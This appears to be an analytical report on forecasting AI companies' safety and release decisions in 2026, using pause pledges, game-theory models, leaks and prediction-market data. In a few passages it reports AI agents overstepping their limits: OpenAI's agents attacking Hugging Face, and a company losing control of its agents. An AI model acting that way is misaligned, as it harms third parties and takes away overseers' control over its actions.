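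It is not clear how much the decision reveals about OpenAI's willingness to accept losses. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the decision came just before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. However, OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, so not all its work was lost. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, when a show of restraint would have been useful. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a model that does badly on alignment tests, and weaker evidence that it would abandon one permanently.

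### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic's policy allows the company to count an expected speed-up, as well as an observed one, towards its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The trigger depended on the company's expectations, and the best public evidence of those was the warning in its earlier filing. Someone who instead estimated how much current models were speeding up research would have been answering the wrong question. A forecaster who had put the chance of a declaration by the end of the year at 40% could sensibly have raised it to 80% after reading the warning.

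A securities filing also differs from a blog post because a company that misleads investors about a known risk can face lawsuits, which gives it a reason to declare a threshold early. A less flattering possible reason is that investors would see a declaration of very fast progress as good news about the company's products. Outsiders cannot tell how much either reason mattered.

The declaration is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do next. The February revision had removed the company's pledge to stop training at a threshold, so the policy gave little reason to expect a halt. Twenty days after the declaration, Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining. The same concerns may have led to both decisions, but the delay is poor evidence that Anthropic follows its policy strictly, because the policy no longer contained the pledge.

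### How much a promise is worth

The history of pause pledges supports the view that promises are weak evidence. Companies made them when the thresholds were far away and weakened them as their models got closer. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made its original commitments, argued for the February changes. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. If other companies agree, future policies will be even weaker evidence, because nobody can say exactly when a company has failed to honour an aspirational goal.

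Published policies still affect what companies do. Because OpenAI had defined "Critical" in advance, it had to decide in August whether Astra might qualify, and its decision led to expensive precautions. Publication also lets outsiders see when a company backs away from a commitment. They could criticise Anthropic for dropping its pledge because they had the old text, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no framework that they could be seen to abandon.

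Both arguments allow a promise to count as modest evidence. A promise is informative only to the extent that companies that would keep it are more likely to make it than companies that would not. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that a company would withhold a dangerous model. If 90% of companies that would withhold it promise to, and 60% of the others make the same promise, the promise raises the estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or 39%. Now suppose the company also gives an outside body the power to block the release, which 60% of companies that would withhold the model would accept, but only 10% of the others. Starting again from 30%, that commitment alone would raise the estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 72%.

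Laws have begun to make some safety promises binding. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This should make them more likely to do what their frameworks say, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its Preparedness Framework for its practices, including some that go beyond what the law requires. A forecaster might give a 90% chance that OpenAI keeps a promise in the legal document, and a 70% chance that it keeps one that appears only in the voluntary document.

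## Allowing for rivals, investors and governments

A company may intend to keep a promise to slow down and still break it because a rival has not slowed. Only about six companies work at the frontier, and each watches the others closely, so forecasting what one will do requires forecasting what the others will do.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two equally matched companies each choose whether to slow down or continue. The table gives one company's payoff in each case, counting money, prestige and the risk of an accident:

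| | Rival slows | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company continues | 4 | 2 |

If the rival slows, the company gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If the rival continues, the company gets 2 by continuing and 1 by slowing. The company therefore does better by continuing, whatever it expects the rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the AI companies in the summer of 2026.

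Now suppose that continuing alone pays only 2.5, perhaps because customers or regulators would punish the one company that refused to slow. If the company thinks its rival will slow with probability p, its expected payoffs are:

> slowing: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
>
> continuing: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Slowing is better for a company when p, the probability that the other company slows, is above two thirds. At 60%, continuing has the higher expected payoff (2.3 against 2.2), and at 70%, slowing does (2.4 against 2.35). Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company will slow if it is sure enough that the other will.

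A forecaster cannot see what a company believes about its rival, but can estimate a range. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 80%, there is a 44% chance that it is above two thirds, in which case the company slows. If news then raises both ends of the range by ten percentage points, that chance rises to 78%.

The companies' decisions also tend to match. If two companies each had a 40% chance of slowing and decided independently, there would be a 16% chance that both slow and a 64% chance that at least one does. If they always did the same thing, both chances would be 40%. Questions about whether both companies or any company will slow therefore need a joint forecast.

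Real companies can also reverse their decisions. Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one company pause, then resume if the others do not follow. Suppose the payoffs in the assurance game are yearly amounts, both companies are continuing, and one tries a two-month pause. It loses 1 × 2/12, or about 0.17, during those two months. If the rival then joins for the other ten months, the company gains 1 × 10/12, or about 0.83. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the rival joins is above 20%, far below the two thirds needed for a permanent decision. But Irving warns that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' responses, which companies seldom do.

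### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which companies choose how careful to be. Each company has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a company down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety wins and builds the first transformative AI. The chance that this AI causes no disaster equals the winner's safety level.

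A company gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that giving every company 0 assumes a disaster harms them all equally. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a company does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices that no company can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose two companies know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second company can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second company, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second company will therefore overtake if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1.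 With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 0.5, the chance falls to 50%.

The outcome also depends on what the companies know when they choose. Solving the model for two companies gives these average chances of disaster:

| Whose capability the companies know | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 0.6, e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
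| Only their own | 33% | 77% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 73% |

In the first example, learning about the rival raises the danger from 33% to 42%, because companies that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In the second, it lowers the danger slightly, though complete ignorance is still safest. More knowledge therefore sometimes makes the race more dangerous, but not always.

This is a reason for some caution about the training curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, since they show each company how close the other is. However, the model doesn't include agreements between companies, and companies that want to slow down together would need such figures to check that nobody is cheating.

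The model also assumes that caution increases safety, but this depends on how a company uses the extra time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of having a capable model in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each gain in capability. A danger of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. Slowing down reduces the danger of the next gain in capability only if the company uses the delay to learn how to make that gain safer.

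### From a proposal in June to a delay in November

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, called for work on the systems that a coordinated slowdown would need. Favaro and Clark wrote that if companies could verify each other's conduct, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other frontier developers did too. A company with those preferences is in an assurance game. But they added that anyone who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead, which is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma. Verification would help because a company that expects its rivals to catch it has less to gain by cheating. Favaro and Clark thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, since it would mainly change who was in front.

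According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), OpenAI had taken a different position two days earlier, arguing that elected governments should set the pace of AI development and that there were only early signs of AI improving itself.

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A week later, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for the tools to slow down but not for a slowdown itself. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of Google and Google DeepMind's. xAI was missing. The companies gave up very little by signing, but each learned that senior people at its rivals wanted the option to slow, and in an assurance game that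 belief can change decisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training over the summer, and in September Amodei set out three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training. Berkowitz reported that on 12 September the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace, even if it reduced growth.

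OpenAI later said that pausing the training of its most capable models in September had come "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining, which Anthropic will extend if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Ortutay reported that Amodei called six weeks substantial because the American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

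Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises Anthropic for not adopting that length unilaterally. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, the 14-day waiting periods would gain only 84 days.

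OpenAI responded the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

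### What each model would have predicted

In June, a forecaster who saw AI development as a prisoner's dilemma would have expected companies to call for a joint slowdown but not to slow down alone. That was a good forecast until late July, when, according to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Anthropic disclosed a partial pause in August. Neither company had waited for an agreement.

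The assurance game better explains the sequence of events, in which public statements made each company more confident about the others and several endorsements arrived within hours. But it suggests that companies would slow substantially once they trusted each other, and the real companies took only small steps. *Racing to the Precipice* explains the small steps better. A leader with a narrow lead has room for only a little caution, and six weeks is less than the few months that Amodei thinks usually separate American companies. However, the companies in its model choose only once, so it cannot explain why the real ones copied each other.

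The delay also had little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. A 14-day waiting period for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day period would postpone it by about two months. Even a company in a prisoner's dilemma might accept a delay of two or three days in return for a better reputation.

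A forecaster can use the episode to adjust how much weight to give each game. Suppose that in June they weighted the two games equally, and put the chance of a voluntary training delay by the end of November at 10% under the prisoner's dilemma and 40% under the assurance game. After the delay, the weight on the assurance game rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. OpenAI's pauses should count for less because they followed incidents in its own systems. A company that has just lost control of its agents has a reason to stop even if it expects every rival to continue.

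A forecaster who keeps changing the payoffs after surprises can make any game fit any outcome. An outcome therefore tests the game only if the forecaster fixed the payoffs beforehand.

### Safety or business?

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its share prospectus on 1 June, proposed a pause mechanism on 4 June and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fudan University argues that a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from its competitors and raises its value. Evidence that AI is becoming dangerous is also evidence that Anthropic's AI is very capable. A pause might also keep new competitors out. Altman had previously called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Fortune (2026) also noted that the call for a pause coincided with the planned listing.

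Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that AI companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Experts without a stake in the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This strongly answers the claim that the companies invented the danger, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose 14 days when its chief executive recommends at least 60, a gap The Straits Times interprets as a sign of investor pressure.

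The timing of the November delay counts somewhat against a purely commercial explanation, because Anthropic had already raised $81 billion in its listing eleven days earlier. But a listed company still cares about its share price, and Anthropic's had fallen below the offer price the week before. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, though the rise doesn't show why they bought.

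Safety and business are probably both real motives for Anthropic, and they lead to different forecasts only for steps that would substantially hurt the business. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely to carry more weight. If Anthropic's safety work is behind schedule in January, the forecaster puts the chance that it extends the delay at 50% if safety carries more weight and 10% if business does, so the overall forecast is 30%. If Anthropic does extend the delay, the probability that safety carries more weight rises to 0.25 / 0.30, or 83%.

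A company's past speed is a poor guide to whether it will later slow down for safety. Some people want safety-minded companies to get as far ahead as possible, then use their lead to work on safety at the last moment. Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), objects that this amounts to racing. Until that last moment, outsiders cannot tell a company following this plan from one that will never slow down.

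### Governments and releases

The US government has intervened in companies' model releases with little warning. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the two models. The department cited national security concerns without defining them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. To comply with the export controls, Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release and offer it in restricted tiers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

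Few forecasters could have predicted the first order from a base rate, but that order made the restriction on GPT-5.6 much easier to predict. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company is ready and willing to release a model by a certain date, and a 10% chance that officials stop it. The chance of a release is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If officials then restrict a rival's model with similar abilities, the forecaster might raise the 10% to 50%, and the chance of a release would fall to 40%. The company's plans have not changed, so a delay caused by officials would not be evidence of its restraint.

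Governments can also punish a company for refusing their demands. In February, Anthropic declined to remove its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The president then directed federal agencies to suspend use of its technology, and the defence secretary designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic said in its legal challenge that the restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

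A law could change the game between the companies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 1.5 for continuing while the rival slows would cut the payoff from 4 to 2.5. This would create the assurance game, in which both companies might still continue. If the same penalty applied to every company that continued, the payoff from continuing would be 2.5 if the rival slowed and 0.5 if it continued, compared with 3 and 1 from slowing. Each company would then do better by slowing, whatever it expected the other to do.

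Pressure for such laws grew in the autumn. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, state lawmakers called the summer's incidents a warning shot. Lotz noted that by the end of November the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were building. A forecast for 2027 should therefore give new legislation more weight than the record of 2026 would suggest.

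### Computing contracts and shareholders

Anthropic has computing agreements worth up to $517 billion, by the estimate that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. These agreements make delay expensive because the company has to pay for the computers whether or not it trains a new model on them. But if customers are waiting for computing power, the company can use the computers to serve them, and a pause in training costs much less than the contracts suggest. The pause costs more if it lets a rival take those customers. A forecaster should therefore find out whether customer demand exceeds the company's computing power.

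Since Anthropic's listing, its investors have been able to react to its decisions every day. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so they mostly exert pressure by selling. A low share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep employees who own shares. The effect extends beyond one company. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

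In the assurance game, investors change a company's payoff for slowing alone. If they punish the company and the payoff falls from 1 to 0.5, it will slow only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. If they reward it and the payoff rises to 1.5, the threshold falls to 50%. The rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November is a small piece of evidence that investors would reward slowing, at least for short delays. They might react very differently to a delay of six months.

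### Forecasts that change what they predict

Executives and officials can read forecasts of their own behaviour, so publishing a forecast can change what they do. Suppose two companies are in the assurance game and both trust a well-known forecasting site. If the site puts the chance that both will slow above two thirds, each company expects the other to slow, and the chance that both do is 90%. If the site publishes a lower figure, the chance is 10%. A published forecast of either 90% or 10% would therefore be right, but a forecast of 50% would be wrong, however sensible it looked beforehand, because publishing it would make the chance 10%.

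Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose officials will intervene if forecasters put the chance of a dangerous release above 50%, and intervention would cut the chance from 70% to 10%. Any forecast above 50% would then make the true chance 10%, and any other forecast would leave it at 70%. No correct forecast exists in this example because the officials' response changes suddenly at 50%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the number published.

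Forecasts have already entered the companies' debate about slowing down. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* justified their request partly by the companies' belief that they might be close to automating AI research. If the request leads to a slowdown, that automation will come later than the companies expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in 2025, has one ending in which a fictional company's leaders shut down a misaligned system and another in which they race on, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts. After the July letter, Kokotajlo became much more optimistic that people would choose wisely. There is little public evidence that a particular forecast has changed a company's decision, but the people making these decisions clearly follow the same arguments as the forecasters.

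Forecasts that prompt officials to act are hard to score. If a forecaster warns of a 70% chance of a dangerous release and officials prevent it, the Brier score is 0.49, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%, even though the warning may have led them to act. One solution is to publish two conditional forecasts, such as 70% if officials do nothing and 10% if they intervene, and score only the one whose condition is met. A forecaster who only wants to test their accuracy can instead write down a dated forecast and keep it private until the question resolves.

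## Reading leaks, departures and market prices

Companies often make a decision some time before they announce it. In the meantime, outsiders may notice indirect signs, such as a newspaper report, a resignation or a run of unusual bets. A sign should change a forecast less if it also appears often when no announcement is coming.

### How far one sign should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a company will release its next model this month, and a newspaper then reports that it will. Judging by past cases, the forecaster thinks such reports appear before 60% of releases, but also in 10% of months without one. The report is therefore six times likelier if a release is coming. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and use it to multiply the odds:

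> odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

The rate of false alarms is harder to estimate, because people tend to remember the leaks that came true. If such reports appear in 30% of months without a release, the ratio is only 2 and the forecast rises to 18%. A month without any report is also evidence and, with the original figures, should lower the forecast from 10% to about 5%.

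Suppose a second newspaper publishes the same story. If its reporters found a separate source, the forecaster can multiply the odds by 6 again, which gives 36 to 9, or 80%. If they spoke to the same employee or rewrote the first report, the forecast should stay at 40%. Forecasting 80% when the right probability is 40% raises the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40.

Outsiders often can't tell whether the second newspaper had its own source. Suppose there is an even chance that it did, and that a newspaper without one repeats such stories half the time, true or not. The chance of a second report is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 if a release is coming and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 if not. The ratio is about 1.8, so the forecast rises to 55%. Even two separate sources may be describing the same plan, and both will be wrong if the chief executive changes it.

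### Costly and cheap signs

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal can be convincing if it is more expensive for dishonest senders than for honest ones. A chief executive can hint at a launch for free whether or not the product is ready, so the likelihood ratio of a hint is close to 1. Hardly anyone would spend billions of dollars on a data centre just to mislead a rival. However, a signal that is expensive to fake may still have little to do with the forecaster's question.

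**Press leaks** carry very different risks for different sources. An employee who reveals a secret risks dismissal, while a company that briefs a friendly reporter risks almost nothing and may excite customers or investors. Employees who oppose a decision may also gain from publicity. In 2026, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon despite opposition from employees. Those employees had an obvious interest in the story coming out, but that does not show who leaked it.

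Leaks often describe a plan correctly but get its date wrong. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI intended to release a model code-named Orion by December. Altman dismissed the report as fake news, but the model came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. In July 2025 The Verge correctly reported that GPT-5 would arrive in August.

**Resignations** can signal serious concern, because people who leave give up a salary and perhaps shares, and may face legal trouble if they criticise the company publicly. But people also resign to join a rival, start a company or rest. Suppose a company loses ten senior safety staff a year. At that rate, at least one will leave in 57% of months. If that rises to 80% when the company is about to retreat from a safety promise, a month with a departure is only 1.4 times as likely before a retreat, and seeing one should move a 10% forecast of a retreat to 14%.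 Three or more would normally leave in only 5% of months. If the chance is 20% before a retreat, the forecast rises to 30%, unless they left for a shared reason such as a chance to sell their shares.

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. The letter was about much broader worries and did not announce a change of policy, so it was not a clear early warning of that decision. Staff warnings are more useful when they describe something specific that other people can check.

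**Job advertisements** are cheap to publish, though filling the post costs money. They can attract good candidates and make a company look responsible. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000. The advertisement was reasonable evidence that OpenAI expected more dangerous models, but poor evidence that its preparedness team would last. The disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded the team came seven months later.

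**Model names in software** usually become public by accident, so their appearance doesn't depend on someone having a motive to leak them. Engineers often add a name while preparing a release, so a new name is a good sign that a release is near. On 10 April 2025 Tibor Blaho, an engineer who searches ChatGPT's code for clues, found references to two unreleased models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI released both six days later. However, names can also belong to tests that don't lead to a release, and a company that knows people are looking could easily plant one.

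**Data-centre construction** is visible from the air and very hard to fake. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed xAI's use of gas turbines in Memphis, published thermal images that showed at least 33 of them running, though the city's mayor had said that only 15 were in use. The group gained from the story, but the images depended less on its honesty than a rumour would have. They were good evidence of how xAI treated local rules and how badly it wanted electricity, but almost no evidence of when it would release a model, because a company can use the same computers for training or for serving customers.

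**Executives' statements** are more credible when they hurt the company than when they help it. Announcing a delay disappoints customers, so a company has less reason to invent one. Promises of launches deserve less trust. Musk said xAI would release Grok 5 by the end of 2025, and it did not. In February 2025 Altman said OpenAI would not release o3 as a separate model, and in April he said it would. He was probably sincere both times, but the plan had changed. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. Forecasters may well overestimate how often executives meet their launch dates too, though a company's launch date is not quite a personal goal.

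### The bets on OpenAI

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for trading on its secrets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

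Wired also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket's trades are on a public ledger that shows each trader's wallet, or account, but not the owner's name. Unusual Whales looked for suspicious bets on OpenAI made since March 2023, based on the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser.

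The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser in October 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, another new wallet appeared two days after the board dismissed Altman. It bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded again. Newspapers were already reporting talks about his return by the time of the bet, so the wallet's owner was not necessarily an insider.

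Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* gives the same figures and credits them to Wired and Unusual Whales. A forecaster who read all three articles would still have only one source for the wallets. The dismissal is better established because an OpenAI spokesperson commented on it, but no public evidence connects the dismissed employee to the 13 wallets.

Thirteen wallets may also belong to one person, or to one insider and twelve imitators. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, told Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) that large traders and bots often copy unusual bets. The collective's study of military markets looked for new accounts that had won a long-shot bet, which makes the 97.2% win rate of its most suspicious group less surprising. To use a cluster of new wallets as a sign of a coming launch,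 a forecaster needs to know how often similar clusters bet on launches that did not happen.

Insider trading may be rare across prediction markets as a whole. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, cite a study of Polymarket that identified 967 likely insider accounts out of about 1.72 million, active in 6% of markets. Markets on product launches probably attract more insider trading than average, because many employees know the launch date in advance.

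*From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026), which includes the browser launch among its cases, flagged 210,718 suspicious wallet-market pairs, with a win rate of 69.9%. This rate is hard to interpret on its own because many of the bets were on outcomes that were already likely. According to Macey and Enriques, a later version of the study shows that the flagged traders backed the winning side 75.03% of the time, compared with the 74.35% implied by market prices. Only the most suspicious bets did much better than their prices implied.

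### What insiders do to a price

A 1985 model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom shows how insiders can make a price more accurate and drive other people away. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company launches a product this week, and public evidence suggests a 30% chance of a launch. A market maker, who offers to buy and sell at any time, knows that 10% of customers are insiders. Insiders buy if the launch is coming and sell if it is not, while everyone else buys or sells at random.

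The chance that the next customer buys is then 0.55 if the launch is coming (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) and 0.45 if it is not. A purchase therefore raises the probability of a launch from 30% to 34%, and a sale lowers it to 26%. To avoid losing money, the market maker must sell at 34 cents and buy at 26.

If 30% of customers are insiders, those prices become 44 and 19 cents. Each trade moves the price further, so it approaches the truth sooner. But an ordinary buyer pays 44 cents for a contract worth 30 cents on average, losing 14 cents instead of 4. Some ordinary traders will leave. Their losses also funded the research of skilled outsiders, who may leave too. The price could then become less accurate on days when insiders have no private information.

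Insiders are most likely to make a market price more accurate shortly before a launch. Months ahead, the company may not have chosen a date, and even an employee who knows the plan has to tie up money in a bet and risk the company changing its mind. The price of a bet on a launch months away therefore mostly reflects what outsiders already know.

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) measured how well Polymarket prices anticipated 208 unscheduled geopolitical events. One day before the first public report, prices had correctly predicted only 56% of them, compared with all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. About one eighth of the information in the prices of geopolitical contracts was about when an event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would. Following any group of accounts did not help to predict an event within days once the current price was known. AI launches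 may be easier to predict because companies schedule them privately, but the result is a good reason not to rely on identifying well-informed accounts.

A forecaster can separate the two kinds of information by comparing contracts with different deadlines. Suppose a contract on a release by the end of January costs 20 cents and one on a release by the end of June costs 80. These prices imply that a release that happens by the end of June has a 25% chance (0.20 / 0.80) of happening by the end of January. If the prices then rise to 60 and 85 cents, that chance rises to 71%, which suggests that someone has learned the date. If they instead rise to 24 and 95 cents, it stays at about 25%, and traders have only become surer that the release will happen by the end of June.

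Market prices can move without news. Nechepurenko (2026) had to correct for the usual fall in price as a deadline approaches in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*. *Crowds Believe in You* describes an experiment on Manifold in which random bets moved prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets that had fewer traders.

Forecasters who use market prices can also count the same evidence twice. If a newspaper report has already moved the market from 10% to 40%, a forecaster who starts from 40% and multiplies the odds by 6 for the report will wrongly get 80%.

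### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended informed betting because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Macey and Enriques develop the argument by comparing prediction markets with stock markets. Stock markets raise money for companies and hold people's savings, so insiders do harm if they scare investors away. Prediction markets mainly produce forecasts, which better-informed traders improve and anyone can read for free in the prices. Macey and Enriques would still punish people who break a duty of confidence, as the OpenAI employee apparently did, but not people who simply know more than others.

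Mitts and Ofir are more critical of insider betting. In their view, insiders who bet on a secret product launch profit from stolen trade secrets, at the expense of bettors who lack that information. Insider betting may also add little accuracy. The study that found the 967 accounts attributes most of Polymarket's accuracy to about 3% of traders, who are skilled at using public information. Insiders could still contribute more in a market on one company's launch date, where there is little public information to analyse.

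Hanson (2007), in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, argued that if well-informed traders harm a firm but not third parties, each firm should decide whether to allow them. OpenAI has chosen not to allow them. In early 2026, the two large exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, changed their rules to stop employees from trading in markets about their employers. In May, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential search rankings to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket, and Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports that the defence is preparing to contest the charges. As trading becomes riskier for employees, a quiet market becomes weaker evidence that no launch is coming.

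For AI companies, the most serious objection is that some traders can change the outcome. An engineer who has bet $20,000 on a launch by Friday has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw discovered on Thursday. Macey and Enriques want exchanges to refuse by default to list contracts whose outcome one person or a small group can control, unless safeguards remove that influence. That could rule out many of the questions about releases and pauses that forecasters most want answered. Sites where forecasters do not bet money, such as Metaculus, could still host these questions, but insiders would have less reason to reveal what they know.

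## Choosing a forecasting method and checking its record

Base rates, bargaining models and market prices can give very different forecasts of the same decision, so it helps to know which have worked before. No one seems to have run a large test of them on AI companies. The closest evidence comes from pay disputes, boardrooms and the US Supreme Court, where small groups also decide in private.

### Role-play against game theory

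Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested three methods on six real disputes. Everyone received the same disguised account of a dispute and the same list of possible decisions. In the first method, people with no special knowledge used their judgement. In the second, 21 game theorists who answered an appeal sent to 558 used whatever approach they liked. The third was role-playing. Each participant, usually a student, read one role, met the others in character and negotiated until the group reached a decision or ran out of time. Green treated the group's decision as its forecast.

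The role-players' forecasts were right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Choosing at random would have given 27%.

The game theorists' lead over the novices came almost entirely from one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a harmful drug. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) left out that case because the two sides had not dealt with each other, and added three new disputes. Across the eight disputes, game theorists and novices were each right 31% of the time, while role-players were right 62% of the time. When Green combined the role-play forecasts for each dispute, seven of the eight combined forecasts were right. The 77 people whom Green and a colleague had asked beforehand expected game theorists to do best.

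Two of Green's cases resemble decisions at an AI company. In one, based on a dispute inside British Steel, managers with conflicting interests had to decide whether to buy new steel plants. The managers decided to buy two, as did 10 of the 17 role-play groups. The game theorists mostly predicted no purchase, and only 22% of their forecasts were right.

The drug company's decision more closely resembles releasing a risky model, because the people who would bear the harm had no say in the decision. Game theorists were right 84% of the time, compared with 76% for role-players. One explanation is that the board had nobody to bargain with and followed its own interests. Role-play may therefore add little when forecasting a release that a chief executive can approve alone. It should help more when rivals, officials or factions inside the company respond to each other, as they did over slowing AI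 development in 2026.

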